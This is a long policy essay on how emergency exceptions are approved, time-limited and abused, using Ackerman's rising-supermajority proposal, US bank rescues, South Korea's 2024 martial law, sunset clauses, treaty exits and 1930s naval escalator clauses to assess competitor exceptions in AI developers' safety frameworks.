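Voting rules are the core of the regime that Ackerman proposed for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then ends unless the legislature votes to continue it, and each renewal needs a larger majority. In a legislature of 100 members, all voting, the scheme would work like this:

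| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive acts alone | One or two weeks | None | – |
| First vote | Two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| Second vote | Two months | 60 | 41 |
| Third vote | Two months | 70 | 31 |
| Each later vote | Two months | 80 | 21 |

Few governments can keep the support of four fifths of a legislature for long, so Ackerman expects nearly all emergencies to end within six to eight months. A government couldn't avoid the higher thresholds by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another the next day, because the required majority would fall as gradually as it had risen.

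The scheme gives a minority little power at the start, when hardly anyone wants to vote against the government. A few months later, a legislator who has already voted for the emergency twice can oppose a third extension without looking weak on terrorism, and 21 or 31 such legislators may be enough to block it. Ackerman also expects the later votes to influence the president from the beginning. A president who will need the opposition's support in two months has a reason to use his powers sparingly, and his party will find it harder to campaign as the country's only defender.

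But a president who needs opposition votes also has more reason to hide anything that might lose those votes, such as the detention of innocent people. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give the committees immediate access to all government documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary.

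### Would a minority refuse?

Tribe and Gudridge doubt that the votes would work as Ackerman intends. They cite research suggesting that people often suppress their doubts when everyone around them seems to agree, and that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Repeated votes and supermajority rules may strengthen both tendencies, so each extension could win over more of the undecided. Tribe and Gudridge also expect politicians to be drawn to the label "emergency". Few politicians, for example, would want to tell the families of a dozen people killed in a shopping mall that the attack was not serious enough to count as one.

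Ackerman (2004) replies that much of this research concerns jurors, who are new to making such decisions, whereas legislators deal with competing pressures every day. He adds that if supermajority rules produced waves of agreement, his critics should also want to abolish the two-thirds vote for overriding a veto. The comparison is imperfect because Congress does not vote on the same veto every two months. But for the critics' argument to hold, the pressure to conform would have to raise support for continuing the emergency from just over half to four fifths within about six months, while the memory of the attack was fading.

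Ackerman admits that his scheme depends on a minority willing to refuse an extension. He cites a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for individual rights, as evidence that such a minority existed. In the Congress that sat after the attacks of September 11, 115 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives sided with the organisation on 80 per cent of the issues it scored. If every member voted, 88 could block an extension that needed 80 per cent. But voting with a campaign group on an ordinary bill is much easier than voting to end an emergency. In October 2001 only 66 members voted against the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers.

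India's experience in 1975 is a more serious warning about supermajority rules. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi obtained a declaration of emergency after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing. The lower house approved it by 336 votes to 59, or 85 per cent of those voting, which would have met even Ackerman's highest threshold. Her party already held about two thirds of the seats, and she had jailed many opposition members. Measured against all of the house's roughly 520 members, including those in prison, her support was about 65 per cent, enough for Ackerman's second vote but not his third. India's parliament later tightened the rule, and since 1978 both houses have had to approve a national emergency by two thirds of those voting and a majority of all members.

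### The objection that the scheme defeats itself

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. Ackerman believes that after each attack, frightened or opportunistic politicians will pass repressive laws, but he relies on politicians to adopt his scheme and let a minority stop them. Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?*, describe this as a common mistake in legal theory, in which a scholar attributes a problem to officials' selfish motives and then proposes a solution that those officials would adopt only if they were public-spirited.

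Ackerman had answered a similar objection two years before Vermeule's article. David Cole, a law professor, had pointed out that Congress usually rallies around the president in a crisis. Ackerman agreed, and said this was why Congress should pass the law in calmer times. His answer removes the contradiction, because the same politicians can want different things in a calm year and in the week after an attack.

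Ackerman thinks his scheme has no chance as an amendment to the US Constitution, so he proposes an ordinary statute. He does not explain why the statute would survive the next attack. A later Congress could repeal it by ordinary legislation, without 80 per cent of the votes. A rising-majority requirement is therefore much safer in a constitution that is hard to amend.

South Africa has a milder version in its constitution. The National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, but every further extension requires 60 per cent of its members. During the pandemic the government instead declared a national disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend the declaration month by month without a vote, and kept it in force for two years. Ackerman had foreseen this problem and wanted Congress to repeal other laws that gave the president similar powers, because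 otherwise a president would never ask for an emergency that needed its votes.

### The exception for failing banks

American banking law has an exception that several bodies must approve, and the Treasury has used it in two crises. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least. It insures deposits up to $250,000, so customers with more than that may lose money. A 1991 law allows a "systemic risk exception" if the usual approach would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024), at least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the President. The Government Accountability Office, which audits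 the government for Congress, reviews the decision afterwards.

The Treasury did not use the exception until September 2008.

| Date | Beneficiary | Planned help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Wachovia | The FDIC would share losses if Citigroup bought the bank | Wells Fargo bought it without FDIC help |
| October 2008 | Banks in general | Guarantees for new bank debt and for accounts that paid no interest | Fees exceeded losses |
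| November 2008 | Citigroup | The government would share losses on about $300 billion of assets | The guarantee ended in 2009 without a payout |
| January 2009 | Bank of America | A similar guarantee for about $118 billion of assets | The parties never completed it |
| March 2023 | Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | Protection for all deposits | The FDIC bore losses that would have fallen on uninsured depositors |

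The exception did not become routine. Nearly 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013, and the Treasury did not invoke it to rescue the uninsured depositors of any of them individually. When IndyMac failed in July 2008, many customers with uninsured deposits lost money. The trigger probably explains most of this restraint, since the failure of a small local bank rarely threatens the financial system. The need for signatures may also have discouraged some requests, but this is hard to check because there is no record of requests that were never made.

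The signatures did not prevent a broad reading of the law. The exception seemed to concern particular failing banks, but in October 2008 the two boards and the Treasury Secretary used it for a programme open to banks across the country, including healthy ones. In 2010 GAO found some legal support for this but suggested that Congress clarify the statute. Congress then restricted the exception to banks that the FDIC was already closing, and required its own approval for any future programme to guarantee bank debt.

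Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, and both boards voted unanimously for the exception that Sunday, when New York also closed Signature Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) reports an FDIC estimate that the exception cost the agency $16.7 billion. The law makes the FDIC recover such losses through a special charge on banks, so the officials who approve the exception don't pay for it.

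GAO concluded in January 2025 that the decision to protect all deposits had likely prevented further instability, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. GAO also warned that such protection can make banks and their customers less careful, because they may expect another rescue. Its first report, in April 2023, had found that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which took part in the rescue, knew about problems at the banks they supervised but did not act in time, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

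The bodies that had to approve the exception therefore had an interest in approving it, because a banking panic would have drawn more attention to their supervision and a rescue reduced that risk. They may not have approved it for that reason, and GAO's later finding suggests that the decision was sound. But their agreement is weaker evidence that the exception was justified than the agreement of two bodies without that interest would be. A recent law requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its supervision and widens GAO's review.

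### Several signatures in one panic

Requiring several signatures helps only if the signatories make different mistakes. Suppose the AI developer needs approval from three bodies to release an untested model during an attack on hospitals, and each body approves 30 per cent of unjustified requests. If their errors are independent, all three will approve only 2.7 per cent of such requests (0.3³).

Now suppose that one unjustified request in five arrives during a panic, and that each body approves 90 per cent of those requests and 15 per cent of the rest. Each body's overall error rate is still 30 per cent, but about 15 per cent of unjustified requests now win approval from all three bodies. During a panic, 73 per cent do. Parties mostly invoke emergency exceptions when people are frightened, so the figure for panics is more relevant.

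Extra signatures also delay or prevent justified exceptions. If each of the three bodies independently refuses one justified request in ten, together they will block about 27 per cent of justified requests.

Sharing a decision may also make each person feel less responsible for it. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC in 2008, told her board that she was not completely comfortable with the plan for Wachovia. She had gone along with it partly because the law gave several decision-makers a say.

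### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024. The constitution required him to consult his cabinet, but the meeting lasted about five minutes, and the ministers, whom he had appointed, did not stop him. The National Assembly needed a majority of all its members, or 151 votes, to make him lift martial law.

At 11 p.m. the military issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution allows no such restriction on the Assembly. Police closed the gates, and special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight. They broke windows to enter the main building while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. The 190 members who had reached the chamber voted at about 1 a.m., and Yoon announced at about 4.30 a.m. that he would lift martial law.

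The vote could easily have failed. Military controllers had delayed letting the helicopters into the restricted airspace over Seoul, and many soldiers were reluctant to use force. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that he had ordered commanders to drag members out of the chamber. If the soldiers had kept out or removed 40 of the 190 members, the remaining 150 could not have ended martial law, even unanimously.

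Yoon also lacked a majority in the Assembly. Of the 190 members present, 172 did not belong to his party, so they had enough votes without the 18 who did. If his party had held most of the seats, many more of its members would have had to defy him to produce the same result.

### When approval restrains

The body that approves an exception needs different interests from whoever requests it. Legal separation is not enough, since India's parliament was legally separate from the prime minister but her party controlled it. Ackerman would therefore give control of the oversight committees to whichever party does not hold the presidency, even if that party has a majority in Congress.

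Whoever checks an exception also needs information, which is harder to combine with independence. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC knew the failing banks well because they had supervised them, but for the same reason a collapse would embarrass them. GAO had less at stake, but its full review appeared 22 months after the decision. Ackerman's committees offer one solution by giving government documents to people with a political reason to look for mistakes.

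An approving body must also be able to meet in time. The banking boards met over a weekend, but South Korean legislators had to climb a fence to get into their building. Ackerman points to Germany's constitution, which provides a joint committee of both houses in case the full parliament cannot meet. An attack on the legislature is less likely to prevent a decision if there is a substitute body, but the government must not be able to choose that body's members during the crisis.

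An exception should lapse if the approving body does nothing. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to review each emergency every six months, but Congress has ignored that duty, and a declaration remains valid when it does. Under Ackerman's scheme, an emergency would end unless Congress voted to continue it, so the president would have to ask for a vote.

Yoon's martial law would have stayed in force unless South Korea's National Assembly voted to end it, which gave him a reason to keep legislators out of the chamber. If it had lapsed after 24 hours without the Assembly's consent, he would have needed them inside. Requiring a majority of all members, rather than of those present, helps restrain a president who needs the legislature to approve an emergency, because jailed members then count as refusing. But the same rule helps the president when the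 legislature has to vote to end an emergency, because absences make that majority harder to reach.

The developer's promise involves the same choice. If the developer may release the model "unless the cyber authority objects within 48 hours", an authority too busy with the attack to reply has in effect given permission. If the clause instead requires written consent, the lack of a reply blocks the release, and the hospitals may go without help. Naming a deputy authority in advance would reduce that risk without treating silence as approval.

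## Do time limits and delays hold exceptions back?

Ackerman's rising vote thresholds work only because each extension of the emergency is short, so the government has to keep coming back for another vote. A sunset clause forces a new decision, and how much it restrains the government depends largely on who makes that decision.

| Exception | Time limit | Who may extend it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
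| Roman dictatorship | Six months | Nobody | Mostly kept for about 300 years, later revived without the limit |
| US import surcharge (Section 122) | 150 days | Congress | Expired in July 2026, as other tariffs replaced it |
| Canada's notwithstanding clause | Five years | The legislature that used it | Some uses lapsed, others continue |
| Israel's state of emergency | One year | A majority of the members voting | In force since 1948 |
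| US orders to keep power plants open (Section 202(c)) | 90 days | The energy secretary | Seven orders in a row for one plant |
| US national emergencies | One year | The president | The oldest dates from 1979 |

Six cases can't prove a rule, and some of these emergencies may have lasted because the danger did.

### Rome and Israel

In a crisis, the Roman Senate would advise one of the two consuls, who headed the government, to name a dictator. By custom the consul could not name himself. The dictator outranked all other officials, but only until he had finished his task or six months had passed. According to tradition, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks. Rome had more than 80 dictators before 202 BC, many of them appointed for minor jobs such as holding an election. Hardly any stayed in office longer than six months. Roman historians wrote much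 of this down centuries later and may have made events look more orderly than they were.

The office of dictator then fell out of use for 120 years. In 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome, Sulla revived it under a law that set no time limit. Julius Caesar later held it for longer and longer terms, and in 44 BC for life. New laws and decrees removed the six-month limit before either man had to overstay it.

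Israel's provisional parliament declared a state of emergency in 1948 with no end date. Since 1996 a basic law has limited each declaration to a year, but the parliament (the Knesset) can renew it any number of times. JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency* reports that it did so in November 2026 by eight votes to one, out of 120 members. That extension runs for only four months because a temporary committee was handling the matter after an election.

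Israel has fought many wars since 1948, so much of the emergency has been real. But JNS notes that the declaration also keeps in force certain laws and orders that depend on it. One of these is a 1957 law that lets ministers control commodities and services. This has made the declaration hard to end, because even a member who thought the danger had passed would hesitate to vote against renewal if ordinary regulations would lapse too. Parliament could avoid this by first passing permanent versions of the laws it wants to keep, but it has little reason to hurry as long as renewal is easy.

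### Emergencies that presidents renew alone

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to end this kind of drift in the United States. It requires the president to formally declare an emergency and specify which statutory powers he will use (Congressional Research Service, *National Emergency Powers*, 2021). An emergency expires after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. He needs nobody's consent to continue it, so Congress kept the power to end an emergency at any time by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto.

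The Supreme Court removed that safeguard seven years later. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, it held that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress changed the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives instead of 218, and 67 in the Senate instead of 51. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls this two-thirds majority "effectively insurmountable". One resolution has become law. The president signed it in April 2023, ending the Covid emergency a month before he had planned to.

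The oldest emergency still in force concerns Iran and began on 14 November 1979, ten days after the American embassy in Tehran was seized. President Trump renewed it in November 2026 for its 48th year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) explains that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. The emergency that followed the September 11 attacks is also still in force, and Zhang (2026) reported its latest renewal in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

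Published totals of current emergencies disagree, perhaps partly because presidents have neither renewed nor ended some declarations. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 65 declarations between 1979 and May 2020, about 30 of which were still in force in June 2026. Presidents have declared more emergencies since May 2020.

The problem is less serious than the ages of these emergencies suggest. All but three of those 30 or so involve the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents mostly use for sanctions, such as freezing the property of foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers. Congress might well have renewed many of them if asked. But the annual deadline seems to add little. According to the Brennan Center, a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018, but the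 government continued it. President Obama had renewed it early, just before leaving office, and the next renewal came too late.

The energy emergency that President Trump declared in January 2025 is a better example of misuse. Diamond reports that Trump renewed it a year later without further explanation. The declaration cited an energy shortage, yet the administration was trying to block new wind farms. Diamond works for an environmental law centre, so he isn't neutral, but a government short of electricity would have little reason to turn down a source of it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required fuller reasons as an emergency went on, but American presidents face no such requirement when they renew one.

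### The tariffs that ran out after 150 days

In 2025 President Trump declared the country's long-standing trade deficits a national emergency and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Supreme Court struck down these tariffs by six votes to three on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Court held that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The ruling limited what the exception permits but did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency. The emergency declarations stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *Understanding The New Section 122 Tariffs*.

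Hours after the ruling, the president turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used before. It allows a temporary import surcharge to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, and its limits are much tighter. Anadolu's *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* gives the maximum rate as 15 per cent and the time limit as 150 days, which only Congress can extend. The president set the rate at 10 per cent from 24 February.

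Congress did not extend the surcharge. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, had predicted this because elections were approaching and voters were unhappy about prices. *A 'tariff bridge to nowhere' built on the edge of legality* (ECNS, 2026), a hostile commentary in Chinese state media, confirms that the surcharge expired on 24 July. The president had wanted the tariffs to continue but could not renew them by signing a notice.

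He could still replace them, however, and the day before the deadline the administration announced new tariffs on 60 countries (Datoc, 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). These rely on Section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair trade practices and has no 150-day limit. The administration had said in February that it would open investigations to prepare replacements, so the temporary surcharge served partly as a bridge to longer-lasting tariffs.

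The sunset still made some difference, because Section 301 requires the government to investigate and find that a country's practices are unfair, whereas the surcharge had needed only one proclamation. The low ceiling probably mattered more. By Wiseman's figures, monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026. But as with Argentina's emergency decrees, limiting one power did not stop the government from continuing the policy under another.

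### The power plant that could not close

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order power plants to run in an emergency. If an order may conflict with environmental law, it expires after 90 days, but the department can renew it without limit. The department used this authority 21 times between 1977 and 2024, each time in a short crisis such as a heatwave or a hurricane, and 61 times in the next two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. Those 61 orders cover fewer than 61 separate emergencies, because many of them extended earlier orders. Others dealt with short-lived trouble on the grid, as POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) shows.

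The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that date, the US Department of Energy ordered it to stay available for 90 days. The grid operator had approved the closure and had not asked for help. By November 2026 the plant was under its seventh order. The department says that such plants prevent blackouts, and its latest order cites winter storms.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court set aside the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) summarises the court's view that Section 202(c) is a last resort for immediate dangers to the grid and does not cover long-term planning. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* reports that the department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued the seventh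 order anyway.

Short time limits can make an exception harder to challenge. A renewable 90-day order will nearly always expire before a court can rule on it, and the department can then issue another with slightly different reasons. A single two-year order would have been a more obvious overreach and would have given a court more time to rule on one set of reasons. A limit on the total time under all orders, or a rule requiring someone else's consent for the second renewal, would have helped more than a limit on each order.

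The official who renews these orders doesn't pay for them either. The state's attorney general put the plant's extra costs at $295 million by September (Michigan Public, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*, 2026). The plant's owner has asked to recover the money, which would raise its customers' bills.

### Canada's five years

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare by an ordinary majority, without giving a reason, that a law applies despite certain Charter rights, including religious freedom and equality. This override lapses after five years unless the legislature passes it again. Since no Canadian legislature may sit for more than five years, voters always get an election before it lapses.

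The clearest success of a time limit was in Quebec. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the province's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, and Quebec used the clause to keep much of the ban. As the five-year limit approached, the government had to decide whether to defend the override again, after a United Nations committee had criticised the law. In 1993 it allowed other languages on signs, as long as French was predominant, and let the override expire.

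Quebec's 2019 secularism law, known as Bill 21, bans teachers, police officers, judges and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. The governing party won a larger majority in the 2022 election and re-enacted the law's override in 2024. The sunset gave voters a chance to object, as it was designed to do, but that was little help to a Muslim teacher who wears a hijab, because most voters lose nothing when the province overrides her rights.

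Governments used to fear that voters would punish them for using the notwithstanding clause, but less so now. CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause* quotes a law professor who thinks Quebec broke a taboo in 2019. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta have since used the clause for laws on transgender youth, strikes or political advertising. But in 2022, after a backlash from voters and unions, Ontario repealed a law against a strike by school workers within two weeks, long before its use of the clause would have expired.

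The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21 on 27 November 2026. It struck down only a rule requiring members of the provincial legislature to sit with their faces uncovered, because the clause cannot override the right to stand for election and serve. Four of the seven judges also held that a court may declare that a law violates Charter rights even while an override protects it, but a different majority declined to do so in this case (Torys, *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny*, 2026). Such a declaration would leave the law in force, but it could matter when the override comes up for renewal, because the government would have to ask for another five years after a court had found that the law violates rights.

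Quebec's next decision is due in 2029. The school board that brought the case spent about a million Canadian dollars on it over seven years. Its chair told CityNews that the board would now lobby politicians, and pointed out that Quebec has a minority government (*Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law*, 2026).

### Notice before leaving a treaty

A delay, unlike a time limit, applies before the party is free to act. A state that wants to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs to give only three months' notice, but it must also tell the United Nations Security Council which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

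North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. The Security Council urged it to reconsider, and American diplomats opened talks. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. The treaty's three-month notice period gave other governments time to make an offer, and gave North Korea a chance to accept one without having left the treaty.

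In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at once. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice before suspending it ten years earlier. Many governments rejected this, but even on their reading the notice ran out in April, and by then the Security Council had done little more than express concern. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty doesn't say what happens to a notice that a state suspends. A drafter could close this gap with a sentence requiring any party that suspends or withdraws its notice to start again from the first day.

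The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has a stricter delay. A state must give six months' notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when armies most want mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, citing the threat from Russia. They were at peace, so their withdrawals took effect after the usual six months, between December 2025 and February 2026.

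Ukraine was already at war and could not leave the treaty. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected.

The strict delay had two effects that its drafters can't have wanted. First, states that feared a war left beforehand because they could not leave during one. Some of them might have stayed if the treaty had allowed a narrow, supervised exception during an invasion, though their governments seem to have wanted mines ready in advance. Second, the one state that faced the emergency acted outside the rules, as critics of strict commitments would predict.

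### How long a wait is worth having

A delay is useful if someone uses the time. After a developer gives notice that it will stop having its models tested, its customers can look for another supplier, and a regulator can write a rule. When an attack on hospitals is reported, the cyber authority can use a shorter delay to check whether the attack is real. If nobody has the staff or access to check, the delay only leaves the hospitals exposed for longer.

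Suppose that one in four requests for early release is genuine. Each day of waiting during a real attack causes 10 units of harm, and releasing the model on a false claim causes 40. Each day of checking exposes half of the remaining false claims. The expected loss from waiting *d* days is then 0.25 × 10*d* + 0.75 × 40 × 0.5^*d*. The last column of the table shows the loss if a wrongful release causes 4,000 units of harm instead.

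| Wait | Expected loss, wrongful release costs 40 | Expected loss, wrongful release costs 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1 day | 17.5 | 1,502.5 |
| 3 days | 11.3 | 382.5 |
| 10 days | 25 | 27.9 |
| 180 days | 450 | 450 |

With the lower stakes, a three-day wait is best, and a wait of more than about twelve days is worse than none. With stakes a hundred times higher, the best wait is still only ten days because the checkers find most false claims early, though it would be longer if they worked more slowly. Six months of notice is far too slow for a real attack in either case, but with the higher stakes it would still be better than no wait.

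Exit and emergencies should therefore have different delays. A developer could be required to give six months' notice before abandoning its testing promise, but be allowed to request an exception during an attack and get an answer within days. Without the faster route, a developer that expected an attack would have the same reason as Finland to leave early, so the long notice period would do little good.

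## Does an exception for competitors prevent a race or spread it?

Russia never joined the landmine treaty, so neighbours that wanted mines against a Russian invasion had to leave it. The naval treaties of the 1930s had "escalator clauses" that let members respond to a country outside the treaty without leaving it themselves. These clauses are the closest historical precedent for the competitor exceptions in AI safety frameworks.

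### The naval escalator clauses

The London treaty of 1930 limited how many tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines the United States, Britain and Japan could each own. France and Italy did not accept those limits, so Article 21 let a country exceed its own if it believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which category and why. They could not block the increase, but they could make proportionate increases of their own. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap, and the United States then claimed the same right.

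By then Japan was leaving the system. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the older Washington treaty of 1922, which covered battleships, and in January 1936 it walked out of the talks on a replacement. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March without it. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains two quite different exceptions for battleships:

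- **Guns (Article 4).** The limit was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 if any party to the 1922 treaty had not agreed to the lower figure by 1 April 1937.
- **Size (Article 25).** The limit was 35,000 tons. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, any party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to notify the others, stating exactly what it planned and why. They would then consult, to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to depart unless they had agreed otherwise.

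Under Article 25, one party's notice could release all the parties, and one oversized foreign battleship could end the limits on aircraft carriers and submarines as well. Another article let a country change its yearly building plans if its circumstances changed. To keep the parties from provoking each other into building more, it did not count another party's building within the limits as a change. The parties also exchanged their plans every year and sent each other the details of a ship at least four months before laying its keel, so none of them could respond to Japan in secret.

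The trigger for guns was very easy to check, but its date was badly chosen. The historian Matthew Wright explains in an article for Navy General Board, a naval history site, that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Everyone expected Japan to refuse the 14-inch limit, but Japanese diplomats would not say so that early. Britain therefore ordered three more ships with 14-inch guns, in addition to the two it was already building. Japan refused in March 1937, and the limit rose a few days later. This was too late for Britain's ships, but the United States was working to a later schedule and could still give its new ships 16-inch guns.

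The size limit lasted a little longer. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for its building plans and warned that without an assurance they would assume it was exceeding the limits. Japan refused to give one. Talks under Article 25 began on 31 March, and on 30 June the three signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Under the treaty's text, each country could have built whatever it liked by about the end of June, although Wright writes that the treaty allowed a departure only if all the signatories agreed.

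Japan's refusal triggered the exception but doesn't fully explain the new limit. An exception written for a rival's conduct also let the United States build the ships it wanted for other reasons. The US Navy had begun to think its latest battleships too slow, and its sketches for a faster class started at just over 49,000 tons. American negotiators wanted a limit of at least 45,000. Britain wanted about 40,000, partly to save money and partly because its home dockyards could not take a much wider ship. It accepted the American figure but designed its own next class at about 40,550 tons.

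The clauses did not cause the race, since Japan had decided to leave before the three governments signed the 1936 treaty. But they probably helped get the treaty signed. Britain wanted smaller guns mainly to save money, while American planners distrusted Japan and would have been reluctant to accept the limit without an escape clause. When Japan stayed out, the three governments agreed on a higher limit instead of abandoning limits.

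That achievement was small. The original limits on battleships lasted about two years. War broke out fourteen months after the protocol, and another article then let any country at war suspend the whole treaty. The three signatories might not have raced each other anyway. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, finds that hostility between Britain and the United States was already fading because both faced threats from elsewhere. He judges that the naval treaties failed to halt rivalry, and that their breakdown showed how vulnerable arms limits are when they leave out some countries and some weapons. An escalator clause lets the parties respond when an outside country exceeds the treaty's limits, but it gives that country no reason to stop.

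### Five developers and three clauses

The naval powers agreed on their new limit together. A competitor exception in a company's own policy lets each developer adjust alone, and the result then depends on what it compares itself with. Suppose that five developers have safeguards rated 10, 8, 7, 5 and 3, where a higher number means safer. All five adopt the same clause, loosen as far as it allows and never tighten. Three clauses are on offer:

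- A developer may match its least careful rival.
- It must stay one point above its least careful rival.
- It may loosen only after at least three of its four named rivals have loosened, and by no more than they have.

If all five developers know each other's ratings, the first clause brings them all down to 3. The second brings the top four down to 4 and leaves the last at 3. The third changes nothing, because no developer has loosened yet.

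Now suppose that in each round every developer underestimates each rival's safeguards by one point. Under the matching clause, the top four see the developer at 3 as a 2 and drop to 2. The developer at 3 stays there for that round, because its least careful rival looks like a 4. In the next round, every developer sees a rival at 1 and drops to 1, and the decline continues in later rounds.

| Clause | With accurate ratings | Round 1 of underestimates | Round 2 | Round 3 |
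|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the least careful rival | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Stay one point above that rival | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Follow a majority, judged by estimates | 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 5, 3, 1 | 7, 5, 4, 2, 0 |
| Follow a majority, judged by public announcements | 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 |

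The one-point margin stops the slide only because it is as large as the error. If developers underestimated each other by two points, the lowest rating would eventually fall by one point a round, the difference between the error and the margin. OpenAI similarly promises to stay more protective than a careless rival, but doesn't specify by how much, so a small mistake about the rival could cancel the margin.

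The majority clause is stable only if developers count announcements. If they rely on estimates, each developer rates all four rivals a point too low, wrongly concludes that a majority has loosened, and loosens too. Its move then confirms the others' suspicions.

Even with announcements, the majority clause gives no relief when a single reckless rival goes ahead, the case that worries developers most. The naval powers had one such rival and would not have signed a treaty with no provision for it. And if all five developers adopt the clause, the first three to loosen can do so only by breaking or amending it, so a developer under pressure is likely to amend it.

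Britain and the United States expected Japan's new battleships to be at least 43,000 tons, but they turned out to be over 60,000. The signatories underestimated these ships and so built smaller ones than they otherwise would have. The same mistake is more dangerous in AI, because a developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards adopts weaker ones itself.

### Requirements that changed without an invocation

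By the start of December 2026, no AI developer was known to have publicly invoked a competitor exception. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so an open use should be easy to find. Requirements may still have changed, because developers had an easier way to change them than invoking an exception.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later the company applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect them. That may be right, but the company made its standard easier to meet shortly before having to meet it, and it did not need an exception to do so.

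OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same update that introduced its competitor exception. It said it would handle that risk through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. Neither company cited a rival as the reason for these changes.

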